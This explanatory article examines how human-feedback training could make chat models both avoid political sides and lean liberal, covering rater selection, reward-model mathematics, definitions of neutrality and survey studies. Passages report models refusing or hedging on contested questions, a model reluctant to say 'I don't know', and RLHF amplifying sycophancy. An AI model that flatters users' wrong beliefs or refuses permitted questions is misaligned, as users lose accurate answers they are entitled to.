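# Human Feedback Training, Political Neutrality and Liberal Lean in Chat Models

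## How chat models learn from human ratings

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama start out as programs that predict the next word of a text. Their developers then train them further to act as assistants, and much of that training uses the judgments of people who compare answers and mark the better one. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training is the broader term for RLHF and closely related methods, all of which learn from comparisons between answers.

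Commentators attribute two different effects to preference training. The first is that chat models avoid taking sides on contested questions, making bold judgements, and using language that many people would find unacceptable. The second is a political lean, a consistent tendency to favour the liberal side across many questions, which is sometimes said to include a pro-choice position on abortion. These effects seem to conflict, because a model that never took a side could not lean towards one. They are easiest to reconcile if a model's answers depend on how the question is asked. A model might give a balanced answer when it is free to do so, but still favour one side when a test makes it choose between "agree" and "disagree".

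Days after ChatGPT's release, UnHerd (2022) reported that the researcher David Rozado had given the chatbot several online political orientation tests and got broadly left-liberal answers. The article presented this as a possible side effect of RLHF. The Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems* reported that ChatGPT's answers opposed the death penalty, favoured a minimum wage and were "pro-abortion". Tests like these can reveal a lean but not which stage of training caused it, because they examine a model that has been through every stage.

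### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

In pretraining, the developer trains a model on an enormous body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a tuned model built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

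*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why developers want more than a good predictor of text. A model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Further training has to select some of what the base model could produce and suppress the rest.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers with the same next-token method as in pretraining, and learns to answer questions instead of extending them. SFT only supplies answers to imitate. Lambert points out that preference training works on whole answers and also supplies negative feedback, or examples of what to avoid. Preference training is therefore a plausible cause when a model avoids something.

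*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard historical example of the whole sequence. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. For InstructGPT, OpenAI started with GPT-3, a base model. Paid raters wrote example answers, and OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took about a sixtieth of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Yet raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

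### How OpenAI chose and instructed its raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, which Ouyang and colleagues describe in an appendix. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a set of prompts and answers, including toxic, sexual, judgemental, political and any other content likely to arouse strong negative feelings. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality. OpenAI measured how closely their flags and rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. Candidates then wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored the replies out of seven. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The company used soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement and six points out of seven,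 and made the final choice by judgement.

The screening test for raters favoured people who judged sensitive material much as OpenAI's researchers did. It had no questions about party or ideology and, judging by the published results, neither did the voluntary survey that 19 raters later answered. Of those 19, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and about three quarters were under 35. Anyone who attributes a liberal lean to the selection of raters therefore has to infer the raters' politics from indirect evidence.

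While raters were producing training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first and, in borderline cases, to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Raters also recorded other details about each answer, including whether it expressed an opinion, expressed a moral judgement or denigrated a protected class. About 7.7 percent of the training prompts for comparisons asked for opinionated content, and 1.1 percent asked for a moral judgement. InstructGPT therefore learned whatever it did about taking sides from a small share of the data or by generalising from other topics.

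### From comparisons to a reward

For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. OpenAI used these to train a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number that predicts how much raters would like a given answer. The link between the numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula:

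P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. The logistic function σ converts the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), into P. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change P, because the gap stays the same. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

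The formula treats disagreement as noise around one common scale. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73 percent of the time, and some of the remaining disagreement must have been carelessness. On a political question, though, disagreement may well come from two groups with different values, and the reward model still returns one number. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complain that developers have rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although these models are where values enter the system.

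### What reinforcement learning does with the reward

In the last stage the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in InstructGPT) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off:

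π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The prompt is x and the answer is y. π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the probability after tuning. The reward is r(x, y), and β is the weight of the penalty, so a small β allows a lot of drift from the starting model. Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The starting model π₀ is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, and mistaking it for the base model would be a serious error when working out which training stage caused what.

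The formula becomes more telling with two answers side by side. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x):

odds of A over B after tuning = odds before tuning × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If a liberal and a conservative answer get the same reward, the second factor is 1 and preference training preserves whatever lean the earlier stages left. But if the rewards differ even slightly, a mild preference among raters can lead the model to give one answer almost every time. For example, if 60 percent of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, the reward gap is about 0.41 and tuning multiplies the odds of A by roughly 58. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, at which a 52 percent majority is enough for a factor of about 55.

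These figures describe the ideal end point, which real training runs do not reach. The main InstructGPT models also kept training on ordinary pretraining text during this stage to preserve skills that were otherwise declining, and the formula leaves this out. Neither complication changes the direction of the effect.

### Preference training without a reward model or without people

Rafailov and colleagues worked out the solution in order to avoid the reinforcement learning altogether. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: r equals β times the logarithm of π/π₀, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, that last term cancels, because only the gap between two rewards matters. What remains is

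P(A beats B) = σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

and this contains nothing but the model under training, the starting model and β. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model until the recorded choices of raters become probable under this expression. It needs no separate reward model, and the model writes no new answers during training. In theory DPO and RLHF aim at the same end point, so an argument that raters reward a certain kind of answer applies to both.

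The comparisons can also come from an AI system. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained an assistant without human labels for harmful content, using feedback from an AI system guided by a short written list of principles. One stated aim was to eliminate the evasive answers that an earlier assistant gave. For that part of training, the people who write the principles take over much of the raters' role, so an explanation based on the raters' opinions no longer applies.

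A third source of reward is a checkable outcome, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its share of the computing used in training has grown quickly since late 2024. Checking arithmetic has no direct bearing on how a model should discuss abortion, but developers do not always keep checkable tasks separate from general conversation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of training beyond its uses in the earlier model OLMo 2 to include code and general chat, and the final training stage of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

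### Why "RLHF" is a loose label

RLHF strictly means the InstructGPT procedure, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to earn higher reward. People also use the term loosely for almost anything done after pretraining. Lambert traces this usage to early 2023, when ChatGPT's success made RLHF stand for all of post-training. Much of what people now attribute to RLHF comes from models that never went through the strict procedure.

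| Model | Order of tuning | What reinforcement learning optimised |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning | A reward model of human comparisons |
| Llama 3.1 | Six rounds of SFT on selected answers, then DPO | No reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek R1 | SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT again, reinforcement learning again | Checkable answers, later also preference reward models |
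| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Mainly checkable answers |

Meta tried PPO for Llama 3.1 but chose DPO, which needed less computing for large models and gave better results. Raters compared answers from two different models and recorded how strongly they preferred one over the other. Meta used these comparisons both for DPO and to train a reward model. For each prompt, the current model generated between 10 and 30 answers, and the one the reward model scored highest was used in the next round of supervised fine-tuning. The supervised stage therefore reflects the raters' preferences even before DPO.

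### What would show that a stage is the cause

To show that preference training causes a change, researchers need to compare the same model just before and just after that stage, with everything else held fixed. To test whether it reduces side-taking, they would put the same open questions to the checkpoint (saved state of the model) from the end of supervised training and the one from the end of preference training. Testing for a change in lean requires the same two checkpoints and also questions that force a choice, since balanced answers can hide a lean. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model shows only that something in post-training made a difference.

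Such comparisons have become practical because some developers publish the intermediate steps of training. Ettinger and colleagues released the checkpoints and data for every stage of Olmo 3. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares 21 checkpoints from seven model families, with a base, a supervised and an "aligned" version of each. In at least four of the families, the "aligned" version was trained with DPO. For InternLM2, the study used the true parent of the supervised model as the base, rather than a release that had received additional pretraining.

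The stages are also not fully separate. Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instruction data into the later part of base training, so its base model has already seen some of what SFT teaches. Most of Tülu 3's supervised examples came from other models, including GPT-4o, so it was trained to imitate systems that had been through preference training elsewhere. In such a case, a lean that appears during SFT might come from another company's raters.

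Stronger evidence comes from changing the training data on purpose. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this to study whether language models can tell human writing from AI writing. In the two models with published training stages, the answers changed during supervised fine-tuning, which comparing only the base and final versions could not have shown. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to otherwise identical training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but came out backwards on chat messages, so even a small, accurate addition had effects that its content did not suggest. The equivalent test for raters' politics would be two runs of preference training from the same supervised checkpoint, differing only in whose comparisons they used.

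## What it means for a chat model to be neutral

Researchers have to define neutrality before they can test whether preference training makes a model avoid taking sides. At least six different behaviours are treated as neutral. The table shows how each would look in response to the question "Should the minimum wage be raised?"

| Behaviour | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to engage with the question. | "I can't discuss political issues." |
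| Disclaimer | The model says that it has no opinion. | "As an AI, I have no personal view on the minimum wage." |
| Balanced answer | The model sets out the main positions and endorses none. | "Supporters say a rise would help low-paid workers. Opponents say some employers would cut jobs." |
| Hedged stance | The model takes a side but weakens it with caveats, doubts or opposing arguments. | "Probably yes, though a large rise could cost jobs and the evidence is mixed." |
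| Centrist position | The model endorses a view between the two main sides. | "Yes, but only slightly, and over several years." |
| Even treatment | The model handles mirror-image requests equally well. | It writes an equally persuasive speech for a rise and against one, depending on the request. |

Unlike the other kinds of neutrality, even treatment can't be shown by a single answer. A model that writes speeches for anyone who asks takes a side in every speech, but it may still treat both sides alike. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) contains standards that senior experts wrote for grading AI answers. Under these standards, arguing a side on request is neutral, and refusing is a failure of neutrality. A "should" question calls for a balanced presentation. If a question contains a false premise, the model has to correct it without overcorrecting.

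Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, apply the idea of even treatment to users as well as requests. Under what they call uniform neutrality, a model gives roughly the same answer to a question whatever information it has about the person asking. A model could meet this standard and still lean left, for example by telling every user to support a higher minimum wage.

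A disclaimer alone does not guarantee neutrality, since a model can say that it has no personal view and then add that the case for a rise is stronger. *Jagged Judges* (2026) rates hedging from 1, for a clear argument without caveats, to 5, for one whose position a reader can hardly make out. The hedged answer in the table would score about 3. Near 5, a hedged answer is hard to tell from a balanced one. Because a hedged answer can still amount to a yes, *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) measures hedging and affirmation separately.

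Centrism is a political position, though it is easy to mistake for neutrality because it sits between the two camps. On a proposed increase, for example, someone who wants a small, gradual one disagrees both with people who want a large one now and with people who want none. Sanger (2015), a co-founder of Wikipedia, wrote that neutral text "takes no position, left, right, or middle". Scoring systems can obscure this distinction. The five-point stance scale in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) has a separate label for refusals, but its middle value is "neutral or ambivalent", so a balanced answer and a centrist one could both score 3.

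### Refusing evenly while leaning

A model can also refuse both sides equally often and still lean when it does answer. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In the abortion conversations, most simulated users revealed their politics over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges decided whether each reply took a position and, if so, rated it from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

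Grok 4.3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, took no position in 85 percent of its replies, whatever the user's politics. When it did take one, its replies averaged about 4 for strongly liberal users and almost 0 for strongly conservative ones. These averages come from only 122 replies, so their exact values are uncertain. Scoring every refusal as a 5 would bring the overall average close to the midpoint and hide the lean. In contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took moderate positions on average, but it took one in 35 percent of its replies to strongly conservative users and only 3 percent of those to everyone else.

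Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either, but counts "I think both sides have real merit" as a position. These refusals include what the table calls disclaimers and balanced answers. Refusal rates are therefore comparable across studies only if the studies define refusal the same way.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

Political philosophers have long debated whether the state should be neutral between different ideas of a good life. They distinguish neutrality of intention, which means not aiming to help any side, from neutrality of effect, which means not helping any side in practice. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten adds neutrality of treatment, under which the state accommodates each side equally. For a chat model, treating political sides evenly is closest to this third idea.

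Neutrality of effect has few defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, supporters of state neutrality generally mention it only to set it aside. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that John Rawls called it "undoubtedly impossible". It would also be a poor goal for a chat model. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) points out that a developer could train a model until talking to it had no effect on how people planned to vote. Such a model would have to hide or distort any good argument that might change a user's mind.

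Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible in any sense. The ideal rests on values such as tolerance and civility. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, since even moderate positions are political views, and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. On the technical side, training text and raters may be biased, and because a model's output varies, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer.

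A chat model can state only facts and still not be neutral. Stray explains that a text containing only true statements can mislead by leaving out key facts, picking convenient examples or framing the facts misleadingly. An answer about the minimum wage has to start with something, perhaps workers' pay or employers' costs, and it can describe the policy as a living wage or as a price control. Even reporting the current rate may look like an endorsement of it.

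The claim that inaction helps the stronger side is about effects, so it is not an objection to defining neutrality by treatment. Selection and framing are stronger objections because they affect any answer with content. They rule out perfect neutrality, but some answers can still be much more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Sanger concedes that no text can be neutral towards every culture and period, and defends a "good enough" neutrality instead.

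Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. For a single answer, a model can refuse, say something related without answering, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the answer as biased. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's own views, or come with a public account of its biases. The eighth is a market of many systems with different biases. All of these have drawbacks. Refusal is safe and clear but unhelpful, while presenting every reasonable view takes space and requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Some also conflict, since a model cannot both treat all users alike and mirror each one. Developers have to choose among them, and people with different politics may disagree about which to use.

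Measuring a model's lean also requires a stated baseline, because there is no agreed neutral point. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a deviation from a neutrality that nobody has properly defined. They instead study patterns in the positions people express.

### Neutrality as equal approval

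One possible baseline for neutrality is the judgement of people who disagree. Stray proposed that a neutral answer is the one that wins the highest equal approval from both sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this idea and tests it on 7,434 Americans.

Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that two opposing sides give to an answer y. An answer lies on the Pareto frontier if no other answer wins more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

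y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y on the Pareto frontier

A neutral answer must lie on the frontier, because otherwise an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral. In theory, the frontier contains exactly one point of equal approval if small changes in wording shift approval smoothly and each side likes some answers more than the other side does. In practice, researchers can only pick the best of the answers they have tested.

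The study covered 20 issues on which values divide Americans:

- **Economy and welfare:** the minimum wage, labour unions, taxes on the wealthy, a carbon tax, child labour, student debt, healthcare and universal basic income
- **Rights and identity:** abortion, gun control, hate speech, affirmative action, diversity programmes and transgender athletes
- **Government and public services:** birthright citizenship, deportation, the death penalty, police funding, school vouchers and the electoral college

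Participants' answers to a survey question on each issue determined which side they were on. For the minimum wage, the question was whether they supported raising the federal rate to $15 an hour. Developers' tests of neutrality use a single liberal-conservative axis, but most participants in this study held both liberal and conservative positions across the four issues they saw.

For each issue, the researchers used ten prompts that ranged from strongly for the policy to strongly against it, nearly all taken from Reddit posts. One was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" They collected eight answers to each prompt, each meant to be about 150 words long. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave the two sides paragraphs of equal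 length and ended with the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

Participants read one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, and the main results use the ratings for "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), where 0.5 is neither agreement nor disagreement and 0.75 is "agree".

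| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on the frontier (of 20) | Issues where it was the neutral answer (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
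| Conservative side (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| Liberal side (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

Grok's default answers show why equal approval is not enough. The two sides approved of them almost equally on average, but both preferred the balanced answers. Approval of the other four models' default answers was 0.06 to 0.12 higher among liberals.

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is an achievement on issues such as deportation, but even 0.68 falls short of "agree". When people got a balanced answer instead of one arguing for their own side, approval fell by less than 10 percent on average, although the drop reached 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on police funding.

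### Fair or only inoffensive

Both sides might approve of an answer because it is fair, or only because it contains nothing to object to. The definition should give some protection against blandness, because an empty answer ought to win less approval than one that presents each side well. The study did not test this directly, as none of its eight kinds of answer was a deliberate refusal or a vague non-answer. Participants' comments offer some indirect support, since those who disliked an answer often complained that it oversimplified the issue, and some objected to generic talking points.

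One person's rating of an answer is a poor guide to its fairness. When participants moved from an answer that argued only for their own side to a balanced one, their agreement that the answer was "fair" fell by no more than 2 percent on average. People apparently do not notice unfairness to their opponents, or do not mind it. The definition therefore requires approval from both sides, so that each side checks how the answer treats its own view.

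That check can miss flaws, because both sides might approve of an answer about the minimum wage that left out an important finding neither knew about. Equal approval is therefore better evidence that neither side feels misrepresented than that an answer is complete or accurate.

Low approval is also hard to interpret. Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even careful, balanced coverage as biased against them. Stray suggests that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20 percent approval from each side. Such a score could reflect the depth of the conflict more than any flaw in the answer.

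The survey question matters too. Stray originally wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly represented their view among others, a narrower question than whether they approve of it. Stray and colleagues asked both questions and found that the ratings rose and fell together and gave similar overall results. This makes the findings less dependent on wording, but it suggests participants did not clearly separate an answer's fairness to their view from approving of it.

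Equality is open to challenge as a standard for neutrality, because treating two sides alike can preserve an existing imbalance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that their definition gives small groups the same weight as large ones, and that people often dispute which side has more power. The point about group size does little to answer the objection in the case of low-paid workers, who may be numerous and still have less influence than their employers.

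### False balance

Approval is a riskier guide when a question has a factual answer, because seeking it can lead to false balance, which means presenting a well-established finding and its rejection as comparably credible. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that neutrality of this kind risks giving fringe views equal airtime, and that many people believe the rule led broadcasters to avoid controversial subjects altogether. A chat model trained to be neutral could also give fringe views equal weight or avoid controversial subjects.

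One reply is to balance values but not facts. Stray and colleagues, for example, asked about support for carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. The minimum wage question involves both facts and values. How many jobs a given rise would eliminate is a factual question, and a model can report the evidence with as much confidence as the evidence deserves. Whether higher pay would justify those losses is a question of values, so a balanced answer makes sense.

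Another reply is to give each view space in proportion to its support. The definition in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), modelled on Wikipedia's policy, requires proportional coverage and warns against exaggerating fringe views. Sanger is less sure that space should always be proportional. In 2015, about 9 percent of Americans thought the measles vaccine was unsafe. He believed that children should be vaccinated, but held that a neutral text could not say so. In some articles he would give the opposing view about 9 percent of the space, but in an introduction to the debate roughly half, so that readers could decide for themselves. This fits his definition of neutrality, but it shows how far neutrality can depart from accuracy.

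Stray and colleagues suggest choosing which positions to include by counting the people who hold them. If an answer has room for k positions, any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population is represented. The vaccine sceptics, at 9 percent, would fall just short if there were room for ten positions but would qualify if there were room for twelve. The strength of their evidence would make no difference. The researchers still expect approval to favour accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but the researchers leave testing this to future work. Their expectation seems least likely to hold when many people on one side sincerely believe something false and would mark down an answer that corrected them.

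Existing models do not usually present false balance on settled science. Timoneda found that five of the six systems gave every kind of user firm answers on climate change. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models with 135,000 single-message prompts about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and none of them moved towards false balance when the user expressed doubt. When users doubted climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened slightly when users doubted vaccines. Over five rounds of increasingly sceptical messages about the climate, it corrected myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly.

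## Why human ratings might reward answers that take no side

The argument that human feedback makes chat models avoid taking sides has four steps:

1. On contested questions, raters prefer balanced answers, because of their own tastes or because of their instructions.
2. The reward model learns this preference.
3. Optimization amplifies it.
4. The chat model therefore takes fewer sides than its base model.

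Raters' preferences are the hardest part to check, because developers publish little about the instructions they give raters and even less about how raters chose on political questions. How a reward model and an optimizer treat a given preference can largely be worked out mathematically, and anyone with a base model and its tuned version can test the conclusion.

### What developers told raters about controversy

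In February 2023, while users were complaining of political bias in ChatGPT, OpenAI published part of the guidelines for its raters, whom it calls reviewers. The accompanying post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its guidance. It also says that reviewers should not favour any political group, and that any bias that still emerges is a bug.

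Kopytoff (2023) reported in the Fortune article *‘I can’t answer that’* that the guidelines have a section on "culture war" topics, which lists abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. Under them, ChatGPT should respond to a subject such as racism by offering the viewpoints of others and not "judge one group as good or bad". The guidelines date from July 2022, about four months before ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI updated them in December.

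The guidelines also cover requests for one side of an argument. A user who asks for the case for using more fossil fuels should get it. For genocide or terrorist attacks, ChatGPT should only describe arguments that historical people and movements have made. Raters therefore had instructions to reward neutral answers by default and, within limits, one-sided answers on request. The blogger Boucher (2023) quotes the guidelines as asking for the fossil fuel argument "without qualifiers". When Boucher asked for that argument, ChatGPT began by saying it took no position on such a controversial issue. This single attempt is weak evidence, but the result is unsurprising given OpenAI's account of the process. Reviewers rate answers to a limited range of inputs, and the model generalises from those ratings, possibly too far.

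DeepMind gave its raters a different kind of rule for Sparrow, an experimental chat model described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). One of Sparrow's 23 rules was not to "claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". The researchers grouped it with rules against pretending to have a body or a life history, because people may rely too much on a system that seems human. That reason is unrelated to politics, and the rule calls for disclaimers rather than balanced answers. Some disclaimers that users take for political caution may therefore have begun as a precaution against impersonating a person.

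DeepMind also judged compliance with this rule separately from raters' general preferences. Raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule in conversation, then recorded whether it had. DeepMind trained one reward model to predict violations and others to predict which answers raters would prefer, then used them all in reinforcement learning. An opinionated answer could therefore lose reward even if raters liked it.

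This did not make Sparrow reluctant to answer in general. Glaese and colleagues tested it on questions about stereotypes, some of which gave too little information to answer. On those, its accuracy fell from 87 percent to 65 percent after reinforcement learning, because it was less willing to answer "I don't know".

None of this shows what raters would choose if left to themselves. The survey of Americans by Stray and colleagues comes closest, although its participants were not training a model. On average, people on both sides most liked an answer that argued for their own side, but they liked the balanced answer almost as much. Whether the balanced answer would earn the highest reward depends on how the reward model combines the raters' judgments.

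### How a reward model pools people who disagree

A rater's politics may affect the choice between two answers, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that influences the feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly benefits most users but deprives a minority of information they badly need.

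Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer:

BC(A) = average of P(A beats B) over all the alternatives B

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater drawn from the whole pool prefers A. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

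A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not how strongly. If raters always choose the answer they value more, a rater who slightly prefers A counts as much as one who detests B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in that case no learning method is guaranteed to identify the answer with the highest average value, because groups with very different strengths of feeling can produce identical comparisons.

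The instructions given to raters can also be hidden context. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset, Anthropic's crowdworkers compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52 percent of the prompts, and the one trained on harmlessness did so for 4 percent. The combined model preferred it for 25 percent, a compromise that matched neither set of instructions. Training could produce a similar compromise if some raters rewarded neutrality and others rewarded direct answers.

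### An illustrative example with two political camps

Suppose that 60 percent of raters are on the left and 40 percent are on the right, and that they compare three answers to a political question. The invented numbers below show how much each group values each answer.

| Answer | Value to left raters (60%) | Value to right raters (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −2 |
| Balanced | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right | −2 | 1 |

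If every rater always picks the answer they value more, the left answer beats the balanced one 60 to 40. Each rater's choice counts equally, so the left answer wins even though left raters prefer it by only 0.2 and right raters prefer the balanced one by 2.8.

Real people are less consistent, particularly when two answers seem about equally good. Suppose each rater instead follows the logistic rule, so that the chance of picking an answer depends on how much more they value it. Left raters now pick the balanced answer over the left one 45 percent of the time, and right raters do so 94 percent of the time. Across the whole pool,

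P(balanced beats left) = 0.6 × σ(0.8 − 1) + 0.4 × σ(0.8 + 2) ≈ 0.65

| Comparison | Noise-free choices | Logistic choices |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced beats left | 40% | 65% |
| Balanced beats right | 60% | 75% |
| Left beats right | 60% | 59% |

The left answer has the highest Borda count in the noise-free case, and the balanced answer has the highest in the logistic case.

A reward model fitted to the logistic choices scores the balanced answer about 0.64 above the left one, and the left answer about 0.40 above the right one. Suppose the starting model gives all three answers equally often and the penalty for drifting from it has a weight β of 0.2. Tuning multiplies the odds of balanced over left by exp(0.64 / 0.2), or about 25, and the odds of left over right by exp(0.40 / 0.2), or about 7. The tuned model gives the balanced answer about 96 percent of the time. If a test allows only the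 left and right answers, the model picks left about 88 percent of the time.

The balanced answer wins only if the comparisons reflect how strongly raters dislike the other side's answer. For that to happen, raters' errors have to be concentrated on close calls. If raters made no errors, the same calculation would give a model that picks the left answer about 76 percent of the time. The left answer would also win if raters were merely careless, because a rater who clicks at random one time in ten makes as many mistakes on easy choices as on hard ones. The dislike also has to be strong enough. If raters valued the other side's answer at 0.5 instead of −2, the left and balanced answers would tie under the logistic rule.

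Even under the logistic rule, extreme feelings count for less than they would in an average. If right raters valued the left answer at −10, the balanced answer would beat it 67 percent of the time instead of 65, because right raters were already rejecting the left answer almost every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad, because it neglects the students who need Pell Grants but also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences.

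Raters in this pool also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the noise-free case, if raters on the right claimed to prefer the balanced answer to their own side's, the balanced answer would have the highest Borda count, and they would avoid the left answer, which they most dislike. Under Stray's proposed standard of highest equal approval, the balanced answer would win in both versions of the example, because the size of each camp does not matter.

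The example also shows that neutrality and lean can come from the same training. Raters' dislike of the opposing side gives the balanced answer the highest rating, while the 60 to 40 split leaves a gap between the ratings of the left and right answers. That gap has almost no visible effect when the model can give the balanced answer, but it shows up in forced-choice tests, which remove that option. With equal numbers of left and right raters, the balanced answer would still be rated highest, but the lean would disappear.

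### How optimization amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when tuning makes a trait more common. They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong, but their theorem applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. For balance, it becomes

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

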